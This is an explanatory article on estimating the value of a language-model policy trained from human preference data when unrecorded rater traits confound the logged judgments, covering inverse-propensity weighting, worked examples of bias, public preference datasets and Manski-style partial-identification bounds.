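# Bounding the value of a policy learned from human preferences when rater confounders go unrecorded

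## Preference data, policy value and the confounder nobody recorded

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a statistical model to these choices, then adjust the language model to produce more of what people seem to like. The resulting model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt.

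One natural measure of a policy's value is how often people would prefer its responses if the whole target population saw them. Developers would like to estimate this from judgments they already have, since collecting new ones takes time and money. That is harder when the data omit a trait of the rater or the setting that influenced both which responses the rater saw and how the rater judged them. Such a trait is called an unrecorded confounder, and when there is one, even unlimited data of the same kind may narrow the policy's value only to a range. Researchers disagree about how wide that range is in practice and which assumptions can fairly be used to narrow it.

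### From pairwise judgments to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the two responses and a label for the winner.

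To turn such labels into something a computer can maximise, developers usually suppose that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal rewards give each response an even chance of winning. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response about a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 about 88%. The logarithm of the odds of winning equals the reward difference, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023)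 recounts this history and collects more than twenty separate derivations. However, *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) counts transitivity among the model's unrealistic assumptions and cites experiments in which human choices violate it.

Fitting the reward means choosing the function r that makes the observed labels most probable. If r is a weighted sum of features of the text, this amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues show. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted win rates, so comparisons can fix only differences between rewards. (Averaging those differences over people with varied tastes brings a further difficulty, which exists even without confounding.)

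Developers then train the policy π to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, typically the model before this stage. The constant τ sets how heavily the objective penalises this movement. Without the penalty, training can push the policy towards responses that exploit faults in the fitted reward. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula.

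That formula includes the prompt and both responses but not the rater. If two groups of raters would judge the same pair differently, the fitted reward blends their views in proportions that depend on which raters judged which pairs.

### What a policy is worth

The simplest measure of a policy's value is its win rate against a fixed reference answer. Xu and colleagues use a similar measure, the probability that a response from the policy beats a response from the reference policy. A win rate lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to interpret even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

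Defining it precisely takes the idea of a potential outcome. For a given rater and a response y, let W(y) equal 1 if the rater would prefer y to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. W(y) has a value whether or not the rater ever sees y. The policy value is then

V(π) = E[ Σ_y π(y | x) · W(y) ]

where the expectation E runs over the prompts and raters of the whole target population. The last condition is easy to lose sight of. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, who study records of people using language models of their own choosing, define a model's value as its average performance "if used by the full target population". The people who picked the model are a different and often friendlier crowd.

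Causal inference has used potential outcomes for decades. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, observed that estimating a treatment's effect is a missing-data problem because each unit in a study receives only one treatment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, applied the framework to preference data. In their setup, the prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. If a rater judged a technical answer, we do not observe how they would have judged a plain one.

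Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt three standard conditions under which the average label in the data equals the average potential outcome. Consistency requires that the recorded label be the rater's potential outcome for the texts they saw. Unconfoundedness requires that the texts a rater sees be statistically independent of how that rater would judge them. Positivity requires that every combination of texts have some chance of appearing. If raters' traits matter, every kind of rater must have some chance of seeing every combination, a condition called overlap. No dataset could meet positivity for every possible string of text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a modest number of underlying features, such as length, tone or correctness, determines the reward, and they require positivity only for those features.

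### Estimating value from logged feedback

Off-policy evaluation is the estimation of one policy's value from data that a different policy produced. The standard tool is a set of weights built from propensities. The propensity p(y | x) is the probability that the logging system shows response y for prompt x. Given n logged judgments, the inverse-propensity estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σ_i [π(y_i | x_i) / p(y_i | x_i)] · W_i

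where W_i is 1 if the response in record i won. If the logging system showed some response a tenth of the time and the new policy would give it half the time, each record of it counts five times. The idea predates machine learning: *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a 2025 paper on grading language models, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), cites Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson's work of 1952.

Why the weights work takes one line. For a fixed prompt, the average contribution of a record is

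Σ_y p(y | x) · [π(y | x) / p(y | x)] · (win rate of y among raters who saw it) = Σ_y π(y | x) · (win rate of y among raters who saw it)

The propensities cancel, leaving the policy value, provided that the raters who saw y would judge it, on average, as all raters would. Weighting corrects for how often each response appeared, but not for which raters saw it, unless the propensities also account for the rater.

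*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a system in which Netflix controls the policy that picks exploratory artwork for a film and records the exact probability of each pick as it happens, so nobody has to estimate these propensities afterwards.

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, applied the method to language models. They asked whether human feedback on one model's responses could be used to evaluate another model without new ratings. In their set-up, a logging policy produces a ranked list of responses, a human reorders it by preference, and a policy's value is the probability that its first response is also the human's first choice. They compared the inverse-propensity estimate with a direct method, which fits a reward model and predicts the value from it, and with a doubly robust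 method, which combines the two and is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are correct. They also devised a variant that makes the weights less extreme by using the probability of the set of responses in a list, regardless of their order.

One test used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, with seven responses to each. The small model Phi-3 was the logging policy, and the policies under evaluation were mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3 in varying proportions. The set-based weights gave the smallest errors for lists of more than two responses, while ordinary inverse-propensity weighting gave the largest errors at every list length. The direct method did well with pairs because preferences between the two best responses were nearly even for most prompts, so a prediction of 0.5 was seldom far off.

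Extreme weights remain a difficulty. The probability of a long response is a product of many word-by-word probabilities, so small differences between two models accumulate along the text until most of the weights are close to zero. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes this problem and addresses it by comparing responses by meaning instead of exact wording.

Better weights of this sort do not correct for confounding. When Bhargava and colleagues prove that their inverse-propensity estimate is unbiased, they assume that the human's ordering depends only on the prompt and the list. The proof therefore holds for a log in which the raters of every list are a random draw from the same population. If an unrecorded rater trait u influenced what the rater was shown, the true propensity differs from the nominal one. The nominal propensity p(y | x) is the probability of seeing y given what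 the log contains, while the true propensity e(y | x, u) also conditions on the trait. The estimate requires the true propensity, but an analyst can compute only the nominal one from the log.

### A running example

This invented example uses round numbers to show how much damage an unrecorded confounder can do. A company has raters compare candidate answers with a fixed reference answer. Half the raters are subject experts and half are lay people, but nobody recorded which. The company is running two variants of its model. Its software routes every expert to the variant that gives technical answers 80% of the time and every lay rater to the one that gives them 20% of the time. The remaining answers are plain.

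| | Experts | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all raters | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of seeing a technical answer | 80% | 20% |
| Technical answer beats the reference | 90% | 30% |
| Plain answer beats the reference | 60% | 80% |

In 1,000 judgments that match these rates exactly, the 500 experts see 400 technical answers, of which 360 win, and 100 plain ones, of which 60 win. The 500 lay raters see 100 technical answers, of which 30 win, and 400 plain ones, of which 320 win. The analyst sees only the totals, where technical answers look slightly better, with 390 wins out of 500 (0.78) against 380 out of 500 (0.76) for plain answers.

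A policy that always answers technically would win with 90% of the experts and 30% of the lay raters. Each group makes up half of the raters, so the policy's value is 0.60. A policy that always answers plainly has a value of 0.70, but a company that trusted its log would ship the technical one.

Inverse-propensity weighting with the nominal propensities doesn't change the estimate. Each kind of answer appeared half the time, so every technical win gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and 390 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.78. The true propensities give the correct value. An expert's technical win gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a lay rater's gets 1/0.2 = 5, so the estimate is (360 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.60. But applying these weights requires knowing which raters were experts.

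The bias for each kind of answer is the product of two differences: the experts' share of the raters who saw it minus their overall share, and its win rate among experts minus its win rate among lay raters. If either difference is zero, there is no bias. For technical answers the bias is (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.18, and for plain answers it is (0.2 − 0.5) × (0.6 − 0.8) = 0.06. Both biases are upward because the routing sent each group more of the answers it liked, but the bias for technical answers is three times as large, which reverses the ranking of the two kinds.

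Reversals like this also occur in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of advertising on the Bing search engine, describes a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), because doctors had tended to send the easier cases to the less invasive procedure. Weighting each treatment's success rates by the mix of stone sizes among all 700 patients gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure, nearly the reverse of the raw figures. The kidney case is more clear-cut than the running example, since surgery was better for both groups of patients, whereas experts and lay raters want different answers. It is also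 easier to correct, because the doctors had recorded stone size. Bottou and colleagues write that the real problem comes from the confounding variables "we do not know".

### Sampling error, heterogeneity and confounding

An estimate from preference data can mislead in several ways, and people often run them together.

More data of the same kind makes the wrong estimate look more certain, because it reduces only sampling error, the error due to chance in which judgments are sampled. With 500 judgments of technical answers, a conventional 95% interval around the estimate of 0.78 extends about 0.04 either way, and with 500,000 it extends about 0.001. The true value is 0.60, which lies more standard errors from the estimate as the sample grows.

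Heterogeneity means that raters have different preferences, and it can exist without confounding. Suppose the company had tossed a coin for each rater to decide which answer to show. Experts and lay raters would still disagree as sharply as before, but the estimates from the log would be 0.60 and 0.70, both correct. Heterogeneity makes an average less informative about any one person. The plain answer's 0.70 averages a 60% win rate in one group and an 80% win rate in the other, and a policy that could recognise each rater's group and answer accordingly would have a value of 0.85. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore warn that a model tuned to average preferences may serve some groups badly. That concern is serious, but it is about whether the average is the right target, and the average may still be estimated well.

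Confounding arises when differences between raters are correlated with differences in what they saw. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than untrained users, get answers full of jargon, and also like detailed answers more. The users wrote their own prompts, so expertise affected both the treatment and the outcome. Their examples and those of Jin and Syrgkanis suggest that the problem arises most naturally when people use a product freely. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for brevity and then rate it highly. A programmer with a difficult codebase may turn to a particular assistant, and the same difficulty makes its fix more likely to fail, which biases the comparison against that assistant.

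The unrecorded trait can also be temporary. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers changes in a single rater's state during the work, extending older research on stable differences between annotators. Such a change is a confounder only if it is correlated with what the rater sees. For example, if the longest responses tended to arrive late in a session, when a rater judges differently, the log would mix the effect of length with the effect of time. Recording every rater's profession would not reveal this.

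### Point and partial identification

In econometrics, an identification problem is one that remains even with an infinite sample. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes such problems from statistical imprecision, which decreases as observations accumulate. He credits the formal distinction to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed asking what one could determine if the full probability distribution of the observations were known.

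In the running example, three numbers specify that distribution. Half of the answers are technical, technical answers win 78% of the time, and plain answers win 76% of the time. Many worlds would produce those numbers. The table compares the world described above with two others.

| What the world is like | True value, technical | True value, plain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and lay raters, as described above | 0.60 | 0.70 |
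| All raters alike: technical answers win 78% with everyone, plain ones 76% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Two equal groups with the same 80/20 routing. Technical answers win 72.5% in the group that mostly sees them and always win in the other. Plain ones win 76% in both | 0.8625 | 0.76 |

An analyst with the log could not tell these worlds apart, however many judgments they collected. In the last world, confounding works in the opposite direction, and the log understates the value of the technical answer. Lowering every estimate to guard against confounding would therefore be a mistake.

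A quantity is point-identified if the distribution of the data and the analyst's assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Assuming that raters saw answers at random, the policy values in the example are point-identified at 0.78 and 0.76. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it to more than one value but less than its full logical range, which for a win rate is 0 to 1. Econometricians call the remaining set of values the identified set. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) contrasts partial identification with an older view of identification as "all or nothing", in which a researcher either learns the quantity exactly or learns nothing of value.

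The habit persists, and it comes from a reasonable worry that a correct range can still be too wide to help anyone choose between two policies. Manski recounts that the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a conservative way of allowing for survey nonresponse in 1954, and that by 1977 Cochran had come to think the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He argues that researchers should start with what weak, widely acceptable assumptions allow, and only then see what stronger ones would add.

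*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes two claims that are useful to separate when evaluating a learned policy. The first is that the logged data support a precise estimate if a certain model of the world holds. The second is that the model is strong enough to recover the value the policy would really have. Only the first is true of the company's estimate of 0.78, with its narrow interval. Because the confounder was not recorded, we need to find which values of V(π) fit the data under the assumptions we are willing to make about how raters and responses were paired.

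## The case for trusting a recorded prompt and a known sampler

The analyst in the running example drew the wrong conclusion from the log because the company's software sent experts and lay raters different kinds of answers. The people who collect preference data usually run this software, called the sampler, and can look up what information it used to pick each response. If it used only the prompt, and the log contains the whole prompt, then raters' unrecorded traits cannot bias the estimated value of a policy for the people who wrote those prompts, so there is little need for bounds.

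### Why a recorded prompt can be enough

A language model produces text by drawing each word at random, with probabilities that depend on the text before it. If the prompt is the only text the model receives and no other software intervenes, two people who type the same prompt get responses drawn from the same distribution, however different the people are. So given the prompt x, the response Y is independent of the rater's trait u and of every judgment W(y) that the rater would give.

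The rest of the proof takes two steps. For any response y that the sampler could have shown,

P(W = 1 | x, Y = y) = P(W(y) = 1 | x, Y = y) = P(W(y) = 1 | x)

The first equality holds because the recorded judgment W is the rater's potential outcome for the response they saw. The second follows from the independence. The left side is a win rate an analyst can estimate from the log, and the right side is the win rate y would have among everyone who writes x. Multiplying by π(y | x) and summing over responses gives the policy's win rate among those people, provided the sampler had some chance of showing every response the policy might give. Averaging this win rate over the logged prompts gives the policy value for the people who wrote them.

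This argument holds even if raters differ and their traits are related to their prompts. Suppose the company in the running example stops routing people by group. Experts now ask specialised questions 80% of the time and everyday ones 20% of the time, and lay raters do the reverse. The model sees only the question, and it answers specialised questions technically 80% of the time and everyday ones technically 20% of the time. Each group likes each kind of answer as much as before, whatever the question. A log of 1,000 judgments that matched these rates exactly would contain the following.

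| | Specialised questions | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share asked by experts (not in the log) | 80% | 20% |
| Technical answers | 312 wins out of 400 | 42 wins out of 100 |
| Plain answers | 64 wins out of 100 | 304 wins out of 400 |

Technical answers still make up 68% of the answers experts see, compared with 32% for lay raters. An analyst who ignored the questions would estimate the value of technical answers as 354/500, or 0.71, and that of plain ones as 0.74. Weighting by the inverse propensities given the question yields (312/0.8 + 42/0.2) / 1,000 = 0.60 for technical answers and (64/0.2 + 304/0.8) / 1,000 = 0.70 for plain ones. Both weighted estimates are correct, even though nobody recorded which raters were experts.

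The argument still holds when responses are routed by rater expertise, provided the system stores the exact probability e with which it picked each response for that particular rater. The analyst can then weight each record by π(y | x) / e. For any one rater, the average over possible responses is Σ_y e · (π/e) · W(y) = Σ_y π · W(y), which is what the rater would contribute under the new policy. In the original example, storing 0.8 or 0.2 beside each judgment would have let the analyst recover the correct 0.60 without a record of which raters were experts. Netflix keeps such a record of probabilities for its artwork, and a laboratory could do the same, since it has access to both its router and its models.

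### When the prompt is part of the treatment

The three conditions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapted ask for more than this argument does, because they count the prompt as part of the treatment. Let L(x; y, y′) be the label that a person would give if shown prompt x with responses y and y′, and let capital letters stand for what the person actually saw. In symbols, the conditions are:

- Consistency: L = L(X; Y, Y′).
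- Unconfoundedness: L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′), for every x, y and y′.
- Positivity: 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1, for every x, y and y′.

The average they identify, E[L(x; y, y′)], covers the whole population, including people who would never have written x. The argument from the known sampler covers only people who did write x, so it needs a weaker condition, that L(x; y, y′) is independent of the two responses given the prompt.

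A causal diagram makes the difference visible. In the one that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw, C is something about the user, such as an objective or a level of expertise, and R and R′ are the rewards that the user privately assigns to the two responses. An arrow means that one thing affects another:

C → X → (Y, Y′)

C → (R, R′)

(X, Y, Y′) → (R, R′) → L

When users write their own prompts, the causal graph has an arrow from C to X. The responses are then correlated with the user's tastes through the path Y ← X ← C → R. Comparing responses to the same prompt blocks this path at X. But the prompt is also correlated with tastes through X ← C → R, which can be blocked only by holding C fixed, and nobody recorded C. If a laboratory assigns prompts at random, the arrow from C to X disappears, and C causes heterogeneity but not confounding.

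The relationships in the diagram therefore don't invalidate the estimated value for the same users asking the same questions, but they can invalidate predictions about other users. In the modified example, technical answers win 78% of the time on specialised questions because experts ask most of them. If the company began suggesting such questions to everyone, and lay people came to ask half of them, that win rate would fall to 60%. The same problem can arise whenever paid annotators write the prompts and customers later use the model. Recording C would help only where the groups overlap, because if lay people never ask a certain kind of question, no amount of logged data can show how they would judge the answers.

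Reward models can also go wrong, even when the users stay the same. Few prompts recur often enough to fit separately, so a reward model has to generalise across them. A model that scored technical style the same for every question would learn the pooled win rates of 0.71 and 0.74, and so would understate the gap between the two styles. A more flexible model could learn that technical answers do well on specialised questions, but it would attribute to the question an effect that comes from the people asking. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrate this kind of failure in an experiment on the public dataset HH-RLHF. Inverse-propensity weighting avoids the problem because it needs no reward model, but it brings back the extreme weights described earlier.

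### How the argument fails for the same users

The proof requires the sampler to use only information in the log. An assistant that also uses earlier chats or a user's settings, or sends different users to different models, breaks that condition unless it stores the probabilities it used. Companies have a good commercial reason to build such an assistant. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated people's tastes from votes on Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. In their simulations of systems that choose among ten models' answers, a system that used only the prompt beat the best single model 54% of the time, and one that also used the user's tastes beat it 65% of the time.

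Fradkin and colleagues also simulated how a platform might learn those tastes. In each of 40 rounds, the platform shows a user one answer from the model it currently estimates is best for them and one from another model picked at random. After a few rounds, what users see depends on what they like. If the platform published the prompts, answers and votes without each user's history, the result would look like any other preference dataset, but the platform's method of choosing answers would have confounded it.

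Dropping the earlier turns of a conversation has a similar effect. Suppose raters see an answer of each style in the first turn and continue with the one they prefer. Experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and lay raters 20% of the time, and the model then mostly keeps to the style of the conversation. If it always did, second-turn answers would reach the two groups in the same proportions as in the original example, even though no software used anyone's profession. An analyst who had only the last message and reply would again estimate 0.78 for technical answers. Keeping the whole transcript removes this bias as long as the model sometimes changes style, since otherwise there is no overlap. Even then, "the people who write that prompt" means the people who reached that point in the conversation, and a new policy would lead different people there.

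A complete transcript may still omit something that raters judged. compar:IA is a French government website that works much like Arena. From March 2026, when one of its models had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random whether to show the visitor a new answer gradually or a stored one almost at once. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 265 texts that visitors had seen in both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. If W(y) depends on how the text arrives, a win rate for the text alone is not well defined, which is a problem for consistency more than for confounding. An analyst would have to treat the delivery as part of the response.

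Voluntary voting can bias the estimates even when the sampler is perfectly random. Suppose the company tosses a fair coin to choose each answer, and its users are half experts and half lay raters. If 60% of experts vote but only 20% of lay raters do, experts cast three quarters of the votes. Technical answers then win 75% of their votes and plain answers win 65%, while the true values across all users are 60% and 70%. The estimates are accurate only for the people who vote, and they rank the two policies in the wrong order for users as a whole.

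The problem is worse if the decision to vote also depends on the answer. Suppose experts vote on 80% of the technical answers they see and 20% of the plain ones, and lay raters do the reverse, perhaps because people are likelier to judge the kind of answer they care about. Of 500 technical answers, 250 receive votes and 195 win. Of 500 plain answers, 250 receive votes and 190 win. The estimates are 0.78 and 0.76, as in the original example, even though a coin chose every answer. Turnout is 50% for both kinds, so comparing turnout would not reveal the problem. Because voting happens after the response appears, restricting the data to voters can recreate the link between traits and responses that the coin had broken. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that a user may be likelier to vote when a response suits their tastes, but they assume that the mix of tastes among voters is the same whichever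 models and responses appeared. Correcting for selective voting takes extra assumptions or information about the people who did not vote.

Filtering after collection is harmless if it depends only on the prompt. Removing every question about medicine changes which questions the value covers, but doesn't affect how responses to the remaining questions compare. A filter that depends on the judgments can distort that comparison, because raters often disagree where their tastes differ, and a filter meant to remove noise also removes those differences. If three randomly chosen raters judged each answer and the company kept only unanimous verdicts, the win rate of technical answers would rise from 0.60 to 0.77 and that of plain answers from 0.70 to 0.93.

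### How four public datasets came about

How much these failures matter depends on how people gather preference data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) documents Arena under its original name, and *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) documents the French site. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers the dataset of the same name from the chip maker Nvidia.

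| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Source of the responses | Who judged them | What the collectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The workers who judged | One or two models at a time, with new models over the project | Paid workers, at every turn | Comparisons with the weakest preference |
| Arena | Visitors | Two models, drawn with known probabilities that change over time | Visitors who chose to vote | Conversations that mention a model or its maker |
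| compar:IA | Visitors, with suggestions behind under 6% of queries | Two models, by a rule the paper does not give | Visitors who chose to give feedback | About 5% of conversations, for personal data |
| HelpSteer3 | Chatbot users, who did not judge | Two of 17 models | Three to five paid annotators per sample | Samples with an "invalid" verdict or large disagreement |

Arena comes closest to the ideal. Chiang and colleagues draw a pair of models more often when another vote would reduce the uncertainty about it more. Their rule uses past votes and ignores who is visiting. They divide each vote by the probability of drawing its pair and show that the resulting win rates are unbiased. However, the proof covers only votes that were cast, and visitors may chat for as long as they like before voting or leave without voting. The paper reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users and more than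 a million visits, but the site also offered a chat mode without voting, so these figures don't show how often visitors who could vote did so. Chiang and colleagues expect their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

Outside researchers get less data than the platform holds. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log of 1.8 million Arena votes. The log gives the time of each vote and identifies voters by a code derived from their network address, but it contains no prompts or answers. The fields listed in the paper also don't include the probability of drawing each pair, which Arena changed as it added and removed models. Voters became more likely to reject both answers over the period, so anyone comparing such verdicts across models needs to adjust for the date. Later releases, which Fradkin and colleagues used, do contain the full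 text of prompts and answers.

In HH-RLHF, time may be the most important thing to record. Anthropic replaced its models roughly every week in the final phase, and Bai and colleagues say that the pool of workers changed during the project and that its quality probably improved, so later models may have met more demanding judges. Three batches of data correspond to successive types of model, so an analyst can use the batch as a rough substitute for the date. The paper's section on data collection does not describe how the interface assigned workers to models. The workers' objective is easier to recover, since Anthropic kept separate datasets for those seeking the more helpful response and those trying to provoke the more harmful one. The people who wrote the prompts may be a very small group, since at one stage roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data.

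Documentation of the sampler is thinnest for compar:IA. Termignon and colleagues say that two models answer each prompt, but not how the site picks them. The code's documentation describes an opening screen that offers a choice of mode and models, which suggests that visitors could influence the pairing. If so, people's tastes could affect which models they saw, as they do when people choose an assistant for daily use. The site asks for no account and collects no demographic data, so nobody can reweight its users to match the public. Termignon and colleagues say that its users tend to be people already interested in AI and that schools and universities use it widely.

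Many compar:IA conversations receive no feedback. The Ministère de la Culture's data page, *Jeux de données compar:IA*, lists 410,000 conversations, 149,000 votes on whole conversations and 92,800 reactions to single messages. Even if every reaction came from a different conversation without a vote, about 168,000 conversations would have no feedback at all. These conversations are public, so researchers can compare their prompts with those that led to votes. But as the 80/20 voting example showed, even if people voted at similar rates across responses, whether they voted could still depend on their tastes.

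In HelpSteer3, the rater's traits do not affect the prompt, because the prompts come from two existing collections of chatbot conversations. The subject of a prompt then determines who judges it. People with relevant degrees judge science questions, and people with software engineering experience judge code. Because the data are labelled by subject, this assignment causes no confounding within a subject. But it leaves no overlap, so the data cannot show how lay people would judge the code. Comparing subjects is hard for the same reason. Judgments of science and code cluster around clear preferences and those of non-English conversations around near-ties, which Wang and colleagues think could reflect either the different firms that supplied the annotators or the difficulty of the prompts. They also keep only the three most similar judgments of each sample and drop the sample if even those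 differ widely. This rule is milder than the unanimity filter above but has an effect in the same direction. They refer to an earlier paper for the details of how they sourced prompts and responses.

### The same argument in recommender systems

Researchers who build recommender systems met this problem before it arose for language models. In *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, Jeunen and London (2023) observe that practitioners usually control the policy that collects their data, and that the literature therefore often leaves the assumption of no confounding implicit and rarely deals with its violations. They analyze the case where people lack the original propensities and estimate them by counting how often each item appeared, without the user information that the system had used. Outside analysts of a released preference dataset can easily end up in this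 position.

In Jeunen and London's example, one item satisfies 70% of people, while another satisfies everyone in one group and no one in the other. If the groups are equally large, the second item is worth 0.50. Suppose the logging system shows people the item that suits them better 90% of the time. Nine out of ten people who see the second item then belong to the group it satisfies, so its average in the log is 0.90, higher than the first item's. Jeunen and London simulated two million records for each of a range of settings. The estimate picked the right item only when the logging system was close enough to choosing at random.

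*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can introduce confounding even when they know all the information behind a recommendation, which should in principle make it impossible. Leaving a feature out of the model that predicts clicks does no harm if the feature never influenced which items people saw. But suppose a team uses an extra feature to choose items for one day, then drops it to save engineering effort and retrains on that day's log. The feature affected both the items shown and the clicks, but the new model ignores it. In the paper's simulation, the click rate fell on the day this model went live and recovered the next day, when the training log again came from a system that did not use the feature.

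An A/B test can prolong the error. If only one version uses the extra feature but both train on their combined log, the version without it stays confounded for as long as the test runs. Training each version on its own log fixes this but leaves each with less data. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it tried out a personalised assistant on some users, then trained a general one on everyone's pooled comparisons.

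Standard checks on the data do not catch it. In the notation of the running example, Jeunen and London's formula for the bias is

E[ W · π(y | x) · (1/p(y | x) − 1/e(y | x, u)) ]

For technical answers, this is 0.36 × (2 − 1.25) + 0.03 × (2 − 5) = 0.18, the figure found earlier. An analyst cannot compute this without e. A common test instead checks whether the weights π/p average 1, as they should if the propensities are right. Jeunen and London prove that the weights always average 1 when the analyst has estimated p by counting, with or without confounding. The company's log passes the test because half its records have a weight of 2 and the other half 0, but the estimate is wrong by 0.18.

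## Bounds that assume nothing about the confounder

Someone who downloads a preference dataset often can't find out how the sampler chose its responses, and the company's log in the running example passed a standard check despite heavy confounding. Manski advises starting with the weakest assumptions, which here means assuming nothing at first about how raters and responses were paired. Researchers more often start by assuming that the outcomes they didn't observe resemble the ones they did, which gives them a single number. Manski treats this as a prominent case of "incredible certitude". He accepts the assumption for an ideal randomised experiment but finds it rarely credible when researchers only observe who received what.

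### Deriving the range

Take one kind of answer and divide the raters into those who saw it and those who saw something else. Let e be the nominal propensity, here the share of raters who saw the answer, and let μ be its win rate among them. The value of a policy that always gives this answer is

V = e · μ + (1 − e) · m

where m is the win rate that the answer would have had among the raters who saw something else. The log supplies e and μ but contains no information about m, except that a win rate must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

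e · μ ≤ V ≤ e · μ + 1 − e

Manski published bounds of this form for medical and social treatments in 1990. In the company's log, e is 0.5 for both kinds of answer, so the value lies between 0.39 and 0.89 for technical answers and between 0.38 and 0.88 for plain ones. The range for technical answers also follows from the counts. Of 1,000 judgments, 390 were technical wins and 110 were technical losses, so at least 39% of raters would prefer a technical answer to the reference and at least 11% would not. The true values, 0.60 for technical answers and 0.70 for plain ones, fall inside these ranges. For technical answers, m was 0.42 because four fifths of the raters who saw plain answers were lay people.

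The width of the range is always 1 − e, the share of raters who did not see a technical answer, regardless of the win rate or the number of judgments. No analysis of the same log could narrow the range, because the bounds are sharp, meaning that each end is the true value in some scenario that would have produced exactly this log. The lower end is the true value if every rater who would have preferred a technical answer got one, and the upper end is the true value if every rater who would have rejected a technical answer got one.

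For a policy that mixes several kinds of answer, the lower end of the range is Σ_y π(y) · e_y · μ_y and the width is 1 − Σ_y π(y) · e_y. Suppose the company tossed a coin between the two styles for each rater. This policy would produce the same proportions of technical and plain answers as the log, where 77% of all answers won, but its value could be anywhere from 0.385 to 0.885. The true value is 0.65, lower than in the log because the coin would not match styles to people as the router did. An analyst who has the prompts can compute the range for each prompt and average the results. However, a language model's propensity for any exact response is usually close to zero, which makes the range very wide.

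The derivation also needs an outcome with known limits. If raters' scores had no maximum or minimum, m could be any number, and the data alone would rule out nothing.

### Why the ranges cannot rank two answers

To conclude that technical answers are better, an analyst would need the bottom of their range to lie above the top of the range for plain answers. Since every rater saw one style or the other, 1 − e_plain equals e_tech, and the requirement becomes

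e_tech · μ_tech > e_plain · μ_plain + e_tech

The left side is at most e_tech and the right side is at least e_tech, so no log can meet the requirement. Even if technical answers had won all 500 of their judgments and plain answers had lost all 500 of theirs, the ranges would be 0.5 to 1 and 0 to 0.5, so both values could still be 0.5.

The result also holds for uneven splits. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (Manski, 2019) shows that neither of two treatments can dominate the other if the shares of people whose outcomes researchers observe under each add up to 1 or less, as they always do when each person receives only one treatment. In the company's log, the value of technical answers minus that of plain ones lies between −0.49 and 0.51.

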